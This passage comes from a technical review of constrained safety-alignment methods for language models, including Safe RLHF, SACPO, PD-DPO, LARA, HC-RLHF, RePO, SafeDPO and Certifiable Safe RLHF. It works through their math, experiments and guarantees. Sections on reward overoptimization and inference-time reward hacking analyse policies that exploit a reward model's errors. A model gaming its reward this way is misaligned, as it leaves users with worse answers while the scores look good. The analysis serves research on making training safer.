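| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

The multi-shot policies met six of the seven margins, and the one-shot policies met two. On average, the multi-shot method missed its target by 0.74 points in either direction and the one-shot method by 1.52. The multi-shot method was not more accurate at the largest margin, which it overshot by 2.4 points. Its results for margins of 3 and 4 are identical in every printed digit, so they probably come from one model or contain a copying error.

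The one-shot results are surprisingly poor. In the earlier experiment, the predicted margin was 2.82 and the measured margin was between 2.49 and 3.07. Here, the required margin was 3 and the measured margin was 0.35. The two groups used different numbers of training passes and different batch sizes, so the accuracy of a precomputed λ seems to depend on such settings, which is a reason to check the cost of the trained policy.

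A better λ cannot explain the whole advantage. For a margin of 5, the multi-shot policy was both safer and more helpful than the one-shot policy. If both policies were fully optimized for their own multipliers, the one with the larger λ would have a lower cost and a lower regularized objective. It could have a higher raw reward only by moving further from the reference policy, so the multi-shot runs must have either done that or trained better.

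In the multi-shot results, the first few points of safety come with no measurable loss of helpfulness, which stays between 9.3 and 9.8 up to a margin of 5. Between margins of 5 and 9, the safety score rises by 5.7 points and helpfulness falls by 2.9. The extra sampling added about 150 minutes to a run of roughly three and a half hours on an eight-GPU machine.

With several constraints, D becomes a function of several multipliers and stays convex. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to be more helpful while requiring set gains in harmlessness and humor. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 when the required gains were both 0.2, but did not improve when they were both 1.0. The policies usually came close to their targets but did not always reach them. For targets of 0.3 in harmlessness and 1.2 in humor, the actual gains were 0.18 and 0.94.

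### Safety training as a second round of DPO

Because exponents add, a developer can also reach π_λ in two steps. Let π_r be the best policy for the reward alone. Then

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x) exp(−λc(x,y)/β).

In the three-response example, π_r gives the responses probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. With λ = 1, multiplying these by exp(−1), 1 and exp(1) and rescaling gives 27%, 45% and 27%, as in the table.

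The second step has the form of ordinary preference training, with π_r as the reference policy, −c as the reward and β/λ as the KL weight. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a method called SACPO, which runs DPO on helpfulness comparisons and then trains the resulting model with DPO on safety comparisons. The two datasets need not share prompts. Either step can also use Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. A developer could skip the helpfulness step by starting from a model already trained to be helpful.

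Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B this way and used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model with the original. Using DPO for safety after either DPO or KTO for helpfulness beat Safe RLHF on both measures. Using KTO for safety did much worse, and they could not establish why. The order of the steps makes no difference in theory, and the two orders gave mostly similar results in the experiments, except when safety came first and the KL weight in the second step was only 0.01.

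SACPO has no way to find λ, so the developer has to choose β/λ. Its theoretical bounds on lost reward and excess harm grow exponentially with 2/β times an error that includes the error in λ. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 multiplies the bounds by about 7, and an error of 0.5 multiplies them by about 22,000. More data reduces the errors in the scores but not the error in λ.

Wachi and colleagues suggest a way to try several multipliers without training a policy for each. Their variant P-SACPO trains one policy with a deliberately large λ and then averages its weights with those of π_r. If log-probabilities changed linearly with the weights, giving the safer policy a share q would produce exactly π_λ, with λ equal to q times the large multiplier. They used a large multiplier of 10 and shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which would correspond to λ = 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Real networks are not linear, so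 the correspondence is approximate and has no guarantee, but the merged models achieved a good tradeoff between helpfulness and safety.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, combine the two-step idea with updates to λ. Their method, PD-DPO, first trains π_r with DPO. For the current λ, it then minimizes

−E[ log σ( (β/λ) [ log(π_r(y₊|x)/π(y₊|x)) − log(π_r(y₋|x)/π(y₋|x)) ] ) ]

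over pairs in which people judged y₊ more harmful than y₋. They derive this by solving the formula for π_λ for the cost and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry loss. As published, every ratio also contains π_ref, but it cancels. What remains is the loss that SACPO minimizes when it uses DPO for safety. For a fixed λ, the two methods can differ only in details of training such as the learning rate and batch size.

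The search for λ is new. After each round, people label each sampled response as safe or unsafe several times. The share of unsafe labels estimates the response's cost, and the average of these estimates determines how λ changes. The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it trains | How it sets λ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model and a new policy for each λ | Measures the cost of each policy | None |
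| MoCAN | Reward model, cost model and one policy | Minimizes D on stored responses | Error proportional to the errors of the scoring models |
| PeCAN | Helpful policy, safe policy and final policy | Minimizes D with log-probability ratios as scores | As for MoCAN, if the first two policies match the formula |
| CAID | Reward model, cost model and one policy over several rounds | Measures the cost of the current policy | Error of order √ν |
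| SACPO | Helpful policy and final policy | Developer's choice | Bound grows exponentially with errors, including the error in λ |
| PD-DPO | Helpful policy and final policy | Developer's choice, or safety labels on new responses | Applies to a random draw from all rounds |

The guarantee for PD-DPO covers a policy drawn at random from all K rounds. That policy's shortfall in the objective and its excess cost shrink like 1/√K, apart from errors in estimating rewards and costs. Drawing from all rounds averages out the circling described above. If the policy alternated between giving the full answer 90% and 10% of the time, a random draw would give it 50% of the time and meet a budget of 0.5 on average, although the last policy might be far over budget. The guarantee does not cover a developer who releases only the last policy. The estimation error also grows with the number of possible prompts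 and responses, which is enormous for a language model.

In their experiments, Du and colleagues mostly fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the guarantee does not apply to those runs. Scored by the Safe RLHF reward and cost models, PD-DPO did best on TruthfulQA. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, it matched P-SACPO and fell short of the final Safe RLHF model. It also beat SACPO with β/λ = 0.025. PD-DPO has the same ratio when β = 0.1 and λ = 4, so any gap between the two at that setting comes from training details, not the objective. With λ = 3, training π_r on 1% of the helpfulness comparisons instead of all of them lowered the final helpfulness score by only 0.8 points.

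The choice of test prompts can hide a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. On the Safe RLHF prompts, GPT-4 tended to rate safer models as more helpful too, so Du and colleagues found no tradeoff in its ratings. Wachi and colleagues had noticed the same problem, so they measured helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts, where an overcautious policy is less helpful, and safety on 83 adversarial ones.

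Du and colleagues also tested an adaptive version, which started from the policy trained with λ = 2 and updated λ using a separate cost model. It ran for only 20 steps, during which λ rose and then fell. The results varied sharply with the threshold.

| Threshold | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

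Moving the threshold by 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, raised the reward by 5.7 points. In three of the four runs the measured cost was well above the threshold, partly because the final scores came from a different cost model than the one used in training. The scores also conflict with the paper's main comparison, in which the adaptive version does very well with a threshold of 1.495. In another of the paper's tables, the policy with λ fixed at 3 had a mean cost of −10.60 and a mean reward of 0.14 on the same prompts, both far better than the adaptive policy's results in the table above.

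## Choosing the threshold during training and changing it afterwards

The methods in the previous section use a threshold that the developer chose beforehand, often by a simple rule. For example, in an experiment in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), the new policy had to close 70% of the gap in helpfulness reward between the reference policy and a greedy policy, and this threshold stayed fixed.

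In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) searched for thresholds during training, using a separate measure of quality. Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), a 2026 method, does not change the model's weights. It applies the budget while the model generates text, so a developer can change the budget at any time.

### Where a reward stops tracking quality

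Training on a reward model tends to improve responses at first and then make them worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "proxy point" for the reward at which true quality peaks.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a vague one with reward 0 and quality 0, a good one with reward 1 and quality 1, and a padded one with reward 2 and quality 0.4. The reference policy gives them equal probability, for an average reward of 1 and an average quality of 0.47. If training raises the average reward while keeping the policy as close as possible to the reference policy, average quality peaks at 0.51 when the average reward is 1.46. At an average reward of 1.9, average quality is 0.45, lower than before training.

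Stopping at the proxy point prevents this decline but does not correct the reward. At that point, the policy still gives the padded answer 59% of the time, although always giving the good answer would raise quality to 1.

Some rewards have no useful proxy point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed rewards for the same five outputs. Optimizing the first raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40. The second reward's largest error favors an output that is already common, and optimizing this reward lowers the true reward from the start.

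### The threshold as an outer variable

Moskovitz and colleagues train on two rewards, r₁ and r₂, with thresholds d₁ and d₂. (They write θ for the thresholds.) Finding the best thresholds is a bilevel problem. The outer level chooses d₁ and d₂ to maximize the true quality of the trained policy. In their most successful version, ξ-PPO, the inner level is

minimize over π: KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[r₁] = d₁ and E[r₂] = d₂.

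Many policies can have the same two average rewards but differ greatly in quality. The KL objective selects the one closest to the reference policy, so each feasible pair of thresholds corresponds to a single policy.

For fixed multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂). The multipliers are therefore the weights in a combined reward, and training adjusts them. Unlike the multiplier on a safety budget, they can be negative, because each reward has to equal its threshold. If a reward exceeds its threshold, its multiplier can fall below zero, and training will then lower the reward.

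In practice, Moskovitz and colleagues keep each multiplier between −1 and 1 and give the KL term a weight of 2 − λ₁ − λ₂. When both rewards are well below their thresholds, both multipliers approach 1 and the KL term has almost no weight. As the rewards reach their thresholds, the multipliers fall and the KL term pulls the policy back toward the reference policy.

With one reward, the closed form also gives the outer gradient. Write q for a response's true quality and Q for the policy's average quality. Raising λ changes Q at the rate Cov(q, r) and the average reward at the rate Var(r), so

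dQ/dd = Cov(q, r)/Var(r),

with the covariance and variance taken among responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. This is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from reward among the policy's own responses. In the three-answer example, it is 0.2 at the reference policy and zero at the proxy point. A higher threshold helps only while higher-scoring responses still tend to be better.

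### The dialogue experiment

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned the generated line the same intent (such as informing or asking) as the person's line, and 0 otherwise.

They measured true quality by averaging six automatic metrics, three for overlap with the real line and three for the diversity and length of the text. They chose these metrics so that overoptimization would occur with both rewards, and say they did not intend to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests the search method and gives little evidence about whether people would prefer the results.

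To find the proxy points, they trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, then fitted a surface that predicts quality from both rewards. The highest point of the surface differed from the pair of proxy points found for each reward separately, because raising one reward also moves the other. They used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

The table describes the constrained versions they compared with ordinary PPO.

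| Version | Objective | Limits on the rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference policy | Each equals its threshold | Highest final quality |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the reference policy | Each is at least its threshold | Slightly lower; intent overshot its threshold |
| All-PPO | Maximize the weighted rewards | Each is at most its threshold | Lower than the other two; less stable |

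Both ξ-PPO and μ-PPO beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to choose the fixed weights, the same number they used to find the thresholds. When they trained three times as long, ξ-PPO also maintained its quality better than PPO did.

Lowering the thresholds by 10% made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner. Raising them by 10% kept the weight on the rewards and led to overoptimization. Thresholds from the joint surface worked better than the two separate proxy points.

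### Searching within one run

The preliminary runs are expensive, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds during a single run. They used Nelder–Mead, a 1965 method that needs only the value of a function and no gradient. With two thresholds, it keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle. At each step, it replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two, going further in that direction if quality improves and shortening the step if it does not. If neither helps, the whole triangle shrinks toward the best pair. (The printed pseudocode has the inequalities for minimizing a function, so anyone implementing it to maximize quality would need to reverse them.)

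To test a pair of thresholds, the search trains the current policy with ξ-PPO until it reaches them, then measures quality. Some pairs are impossible to reach, so the search starts near the reference policy's scores and spends at most an eighth of the run on any pair. It also reuses the stored quality score when a new pair is within 5% of an old one. These shortcuts assume that quality depends only on the thresholds, but a policy that runs out of steps has not solved the inner problem, and its quality may depend on which pairs the search tried earlier.

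The search achieved strong quality in 256,000 training steps and about 20 hours on one GPU, whereas ten preliminary runs and a final run took about 1.4 million steps in total. Some searches reached the highest point of the fitted surface, but at least one stopped at a lower peak. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so one of the three starting pairs might already have been reasonably good.

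### A later test with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They used a single reward model, trained on labels from a larger gold model, and took the most cautious proxy point from several preliminary runs.

The constraint held the learned reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was unstable, and response length varied unpredictably. In theory, only one policy meets the threshold while staying as close as possible to the reference policy, so the gold reward should have settled once training found it. The average reward alone evidently did not show whether training had reached that policy.

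The reward model was also less reliable on unfamiliar text. In comparisons with the starting model's answers, it agreed with the gold model 72% to 76% of the time when a response contained only tokens that were plausible given the reward model's training data, and 58% to 62% of the time otherwise. These ranges cover three PPO runs with different random seeds. Dai, Chen and colleagues achieved a higher gold reward with their own method, which penalizes implausible tokens instead of limiting the average reward.

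The primal-dual guarantee that Moskovitz and colleagues cite applies to the average over training, not to the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives a guarantee for the final policy, but takes the thresholds as given.

### Tuning a frozen model

A developer can also limit overoptimization without changing the model's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and a reward model selects the highest-scoring one. A larger n makes the selected response more likely to owe its high score to the reward model's errors, much as a higher threshold does in training.

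*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, which finds the best n using a sample of responses whose true quality is known. HedgeTune can also tune a softer version that picks one of the n responses at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. The best setting for that version is again where the covariance between quality and the reward's ranking reaches zero.

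Their theorem, that true quality has at most one peak or trough as n grows, is stated for any true reward but needs a further condition, such as quality that rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. Suppose the only good responses are those the reward model ranks between the top 1% and the top 0.01%, and those in its top 0.0001%. The selected response is then good about 91% of the time with n = 1,000, 10% with n = 100,000 and nearly always with n = 100 million, so a search that assumes a single peak could stop at the wrong n.

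### Applying a safety budget during generation

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues introduced LARA in July 2026 in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Like Huang and colleagues' one-shot method, it finds the multiplier λ for a given safety budget by reweighting stored responses, in this case the frozen model's answers to a set of calibration prompts. A binary search over λ is enough, because the average cost never rises as λ increases. LARA then uses r − λc as the score in Best-of-n or another method that selects text by reward, so a new budget requires another search but no training run.

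Chittepu and colleagues say that the calibrated λ corresponds exactly to the budget under Best-of-n. Strictly, this holds for a different policy, the one proportional to π_ref exp((r − λc)/β). The two policies nearly coincide when β is small and the calibration uses n responses per prompt, because almost all the weight then falls on the response that Best-of-n would select. With a larger β, the calibrated λ may match the budget less closely under Best-of-n.

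Their finite-sample guarantee is too loose to help choose the size of the calibration set. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β = 1, λ is at most 1 and each prompt has 20 responses, one term of the bound allows an error of about 345 in the average cost, although the actual error cannot exceed 2.

### Results with LARA

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with 2,000 calibration prompts and 20 responses to each. To be cautious, Chittepu and colleagues recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration set and used the 97.5th percentile. This took about two minutes. The table shows their results for Llama with Best-of-20.

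| Budget d | λ | Measured mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The policy met every feasible budget, usually with about 0.13 to spare, which may reflect the cautious choice of λ. The multiplier, which measures how quickly the objective falls as the budget tightens, rises steeply near a budget of −4.5 because even the least harmful of 20 responses is rarely much better than that. Training could reduce harm further by making safer responses more common.

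The main comparison used budgets of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, chosen to suit each model's starting cost. Chittepu and colleagues report that their cost model learned only from comparisons, which do not fix a zero point. The budgets are therefore relative to the models and are not based on an outside standard of safety.

They also scored responses to 1,024 test prompts with separate reward and cost models released by the Safe RLHF project. For Llama, Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as safe, but Safe RLHF had the best overall tradeoff. Methods that apply r − λc at each token were safer than the original model but less helpful. The best of these used a separate function trained to predict the final score from a partial response, which ordinary reward models are not trained to do.

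GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the Best-of-20 responses barely changed with λ. Its helpfulness and safety ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 between the reward and cost models' scores, and Chittepu and colleagues conclude that it was mostly rating general quality. This is plausible, but the ratings could also have barely changed because λ mainly changed features that affect the cost models' scores but not other judges' ratings.

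LARA avoids training the policy, which took four large GPUs for Safe RLHF. It still requires a reward model and a cost model, and Best-of-20 generates and scores 20 responses for every answer. For a heavily used model, this could soon take more compute than training.

### When the quality measure or the calibration prompts are wrong

The threshold search needs a quality measure that the developer trusts more than the rewards. If that measure shares the rewards' errors, the search can settle on a threshold beyond the true proxy point. In the three-answer example, suppose the measure rates the padded answer at 1.2 instead of 0.4. The search then raises the threshold until the policy always gives the padded answer, and true quality falls to 0.40, compared with 0.51 at the right threshold. The damage is limited because the search controls only the threshold, whereas a policy trained directly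 on the faulty measure could exploit errors in every kind of response.

LARA needs no measure of overall quality, but its calibration prompts must resemble the prompts people will send. Suppose half of the calibration prompts are harmful requests. For these, a full answer has reward 1 and cost 1, while a refusal has reward 0 and cost 0. The other prompts have no cost, the reference policy gives full answers and refusals equal probability, and β = 1. To meet an average budget of 0.25, the policy must give full answers to half of the harmful requests, which requires λ = 1. If harmful requests later make up 80% of use, the average cost rises to 0.40, and meeting the budget would require λ = 1.8. If they make up only 10%, the policy would meet the budget even at λ = 0, so λ = 1 reduces helpfulness unnecessarily.

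Chittepu and colleagues present their resampling step as protection against this kind of mismatch, but it mostly measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of prompts. It cannot reveal requests that are missing from the calibration set. A developer can correct for a change in how the model is used by recalibrating on recent prompts, without retraining it.

Recalibration does not help if the cost model is wrong. Selecting the best of 20 responses favors those whose harm the cost model underestimates, so the measured cost can stay within budget while the true cost exceeds it. To detect this, people would have to label a sample of the selected responses for safety.

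## Stricter constraints than an average

A budget on average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. In the three-response example above, the best policy for a budget of zero still gives the harmful full answer 27% of the time and balances this with an equal share of refusals. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of zero even though one of its two responses is harmful.

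The effect also appeared in training. The initial language model's average cost was already below the budget, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with an average constraint did not make the model safer, because the multiplier does not rise while the model is under budget. Training that penalized each unsafe response made such responses less frequent.

Another weakness of an average budget is that developers can only estimate the average from a sample. A policy may seem to meet its budget because the sample happened to contain few harmful responses.

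### HC-RLHF: confidence that the average is within budget

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (June 2025) address the sampling problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, keeps the average budget d but returns a policy only if it passes a statistical test on prompts not used to train it.

HC-RLHF first splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set. On the training set, it maximizes reward, with the usual KL penalty, under the pessimistic constraint

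mean(c) + K · sd(c) ≤ d,

where sd is the standard deviation of the cost across sampled responses. A multiplier λ enforces this, as in Safe RLHF.

The trained policy then answers each of the m prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers. HC-RLHF computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

U = mean(c) + t · sd(c)/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample. If U ≤ d, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero, which is correct only when d = 0.)

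Suppose m = 4,000, the standard deviation is 5 and the budget is zero. The bound is then 0.10 above the measured mean cost. A policy with a measured mean of −0.20 passes, but one with a measured mean of −0.05 fails, even though that mean is within budget.

The training constraint is much more pessimistic than the test. Training repeatedly uses the same prompts, which can make a policy look safer than it is, so Chittepu and colleagues set

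K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m,

where B is the batch size. Each of their four graphics cards processed 32 responses at a time. K was therefore about 1 if B counts one card and about 0.5 if it counts all four, whereas the test adds only 0.02 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 5, training aims for an average cost 2.5 to 5 points below the budget.

The standard deviation also changes which responses training favors. It adds a penalty proportional to (c − mean)² to the policy gradient, so unusually safe responses are penalized as well as unusually unsafe ones. If K = 1, once a response is more than one standard deviation safer than average, making it even safer reduces its credit. Safe responses therefore compensate less for unsafe ones, and the pair of costs −10 and 5 would fail the constraint. But a policy could still pass with 49% of its responses at a cost of 0.1 and the rest at −10.1.

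### What the probability refers to

By the theorem, HC-RLHF returns a policy whose true average cost exceeds d with probability at most δ, which Chittepu and colleagues set to 0.1. This probability is over repeated runs of the whole procedure on fresh data. It is not the share of harmful responses, which can be large even when the policy's average cost is within budget.

The test has at most a 10% chance of passing a policy that is over budget, but the chance that a returned policy is over budget can be much higher. If training always produced policies slightly over budget, the test would reject at least 90% of them, but every policy it returned would be over budget. A developer who trained ten such policies and tested each on a fresh safety set could have a 65% chance of at least one passing.

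The t-test assumes that the average of the sampled costs follows a normal distribution. This is usually a good approximation for thousands of responses, but it can fail when the harm is rare and extreme. A sample of 4,000 has a 67% chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality but requires a known range for the costs. If costs lie between −20 and 20, the Hoeffding margin is 0.68, compared with 0.10 for the t-test.

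### Results on three small models

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with HC-RLHF and with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both methods. The table shows how often the cost model rated HC-RLHF's responses safe, how often they had the higher reward when both methods' responses were safe, and how GPT-4o-mini judged 100 pairs of responses.

| Model | HC-RLHF responses rated safe | Higher reward when both safe | Helpfulness, wins–losses | Harmlessness, wins–losses |
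|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 98–99% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97–98% | 92% | 57–29 | 49–33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 70% | 55–30 | 46–29 |

HC-RLHF also produced fewer responses above the harm threshold than Safe RLHF on all three models. A stricter constraint can explain this but not the higher reward, because tightening a constraint never raises the best achievable objective. Much of the gain in helpfulness probably comes from the change in training algorithm. HC-RLHF used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method with no separate network for predicting returns, whereas Safe RLHF used PPO.

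To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with resampled sets of 1,000 prompts. All 30 policies passed the safety test and were within budget on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, this would barely support a failure rate below 10%. The test never had to reject a policy, so the experiment does not show how well the test catches unsafe ones.

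They also trained Llama-3.2-3B once with each of five budgets from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Safe RLHF trains to meet the exact budget, with no margin for error. A developer could add a margin by lowering the budget, so the more distinctive part of HC-RLHF is the held-out test, which would work with a policy from any training method.

### RePO: penalizing every violation

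HC-RLHF still limits an average. Peng and colleagues' Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) returns to the constraint that Safe RLHF originally set aside as impractical, c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every response the policy might give. This is equivalent to E[max(c,0)] = 0, because an average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are. RePO therefore solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ E[max(c,0)].

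For the costs −10 and 5, the average of max(c,0) is 2.5. The safe response contributes zero however safe it is, so it cannot offset the harmful one.

In each training step, RePO samples responses and uses the sign of their cost to separate safe ones from unsafe ones. It optimizes reward alone for safe responses and (r − λc)/(1 + λ) for unsafe ones. A refusal therefore gets no extra reward for being safer than necessary, which should also reduce overcaution. Peng and colleagues report that RePO outperformed strong baselines on Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

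As in the first section's two-response example with a budget of zero, no finite λ meets the constraint exactly, so in theory λ should keep rising.

A limit of zero also permits responses with a high predicted risk of being unsafe. RePO uses a cost model of the Safe RLHF type, in which a cost of zero means a 50% predicted chance that a labeler will mark the response unsafe. A policy could satisfy the constraint on every response while labelers were expected to mark nearly half of them unsafe. Requiring c ≤ −3 for every response would keep the predicted chance to at most about 5%.

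### SafeDPO: the hard constraint without a cost model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from the same constraint and solve it in closed form. If an unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) if c(x,y) ≤ 0, and π(y|x) = 0 otherwise.

The formula requires the reference policy to give safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a refusal is always possible.

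They turn the formula into a training method by rearranging the preference data. In each pair, one response is labeled as more helpful, and each response is labeled safe or unsafe.

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so that the safe response becomes the preferred one.
- If both are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair.

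In theory, ordinary DPO on the rearranged pairs then gives the policy above. SafeDPO needs no reward model, cost model or new samples. Its weakness is that it discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe. These made up 44% of the pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF, and they tend to come from the prompts on which the model most needs to improve.

SafeDPO can also add a margin Δ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response:

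−log σ(β h_θ − Δ),

where h_θ is the difference in log-probability ratios defined earlier. The theoretical optimum doesn't change, because it puts an infinite gap between the two responses with or without the margin. Actual training always stops at a finite gap, and there the margin matters. Once βh_θ reaches 4, the pair's weight in the gradient is only 2% without a margin, but it is 99.8% with Δ = 10. A very large margin can be harmful, and Δ = 50 reduced helpfulness.

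Kim and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with SafeDPO on about 27,000 pairs. The Safe RLHF cost model rated about 97% of the resulting responses harmless, so by its measure about 3% violated a constraint that is hard in the theory. GPT-4 rated all of them harmless. Deleting the pairs in which the preferred response was unsafe, without swapping any, worked much less well. On models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the harmless share ranged from 95.5% to 97.9%.

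Five people also rated responses to 100 questions.

| Method | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

SafeDPO matched Safe RLHF with a much simpler procedure. Both methods produced models that were far less helpful than the starting model, although part of that drop comes from declining harmful requests.

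### Certifiable Safe RLHF: a new cost model and a fixed penalty

Much of the criticism in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) concerns the cost model. They argue that comparisons can push a safe response's cost into the unsafe range, because one response in every pair must be labeled more harmful even when both are harmless. A prompt with k responses has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels as k grows. In their example with five responses, one safe response has a cost of −0.9, and the loss gives a slightly worse but still safe response a cost of 0.1, which is in the unsafe range.

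The example depends on counting each safety label once. Safe RLHF's loss includes the safety labels of both responses in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. With this loss, the second response's best cost is −0.45, which correctly marks it as safe. If no safe response is ranked as more harmful than an unsafe one, a sufficiently flexible model trained with this loss will not give a safe response a positive cost.

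Their other complaint is that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" even in a refusal. In their test on 1,000 labeled responses from the Safe RLHF test data, it flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58%, far below what the Safe RLHF team measured, so the two evaluations probably differ in the model version, the data or the threshold.

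Pandit and colleagues replace the comparisons with a classifier that outputs a probability of harm. They trained it on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, including harmless ones with alarming words. A version trained on the Safe RLHF data correctly classified 97% of the same 1,000 responses. The Safe RLHF team had found that an ordinary safety classifier gave a weak training signal, so the quality of the classifier may matter more than the choice between comparisons and labels.

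The second change concerns the multiplier. Certifiable Safe RLHF maximizes

E[r] − λ max(E[c] − d, 0) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with a fixed λ. In each training batch, it measures the average cost and applies the penalty only if the average is over budget. Their theorem, which leaves out the KL term, says that if rewards lie between −R and R and λ ≥ R/ε, the best solution exceeds the budget by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within it. (The proof assumes that the constrained policy's reward is not negative. Without that assumption, λ has to be twice as large.)

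Under the Slater condition, the penalized and constrained problems have the same solution once the fixed λ is above the true multiplier, which is why such penalties are called exact. In the first section's two-response example, a budget of 0.5 has a true multiplier of 1, so any larger penalty leads to the same even split between full answers and refusals. A fixed penalty removes the need to search for λ but doesn't make the constraint stricter. Very safe responses can still offset harmful ones, and Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety on average. They avoided a limit on each response because they expected it to make training brittle.

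They tested the two changes separately and together, using their own prompts and JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. People judged the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
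| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The combination did much better than the separate gains would suggest. One possible reason is that the classifier's scores never exceed 1, so a given multiplier penalizes harm less than it would with a cost model whose scores have no upper limit. An adaptive multiplier may have risen too slowly to make up for this, whereas the fixed penalty was 20 from the start. WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, rated 93.5% of the full method's JailbreakBench responses safe, compared with 53.0% for Safe RLHF, so the human judges' ratings are not the only evidence of improvement.

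The theorem describes the exact optimum of the penalized problem. The procedure does not check how close a particular training run came to that optimum, so the theorem does not certify a trained model, despite the method's name.

### RAD: comparing whole distributions of cost

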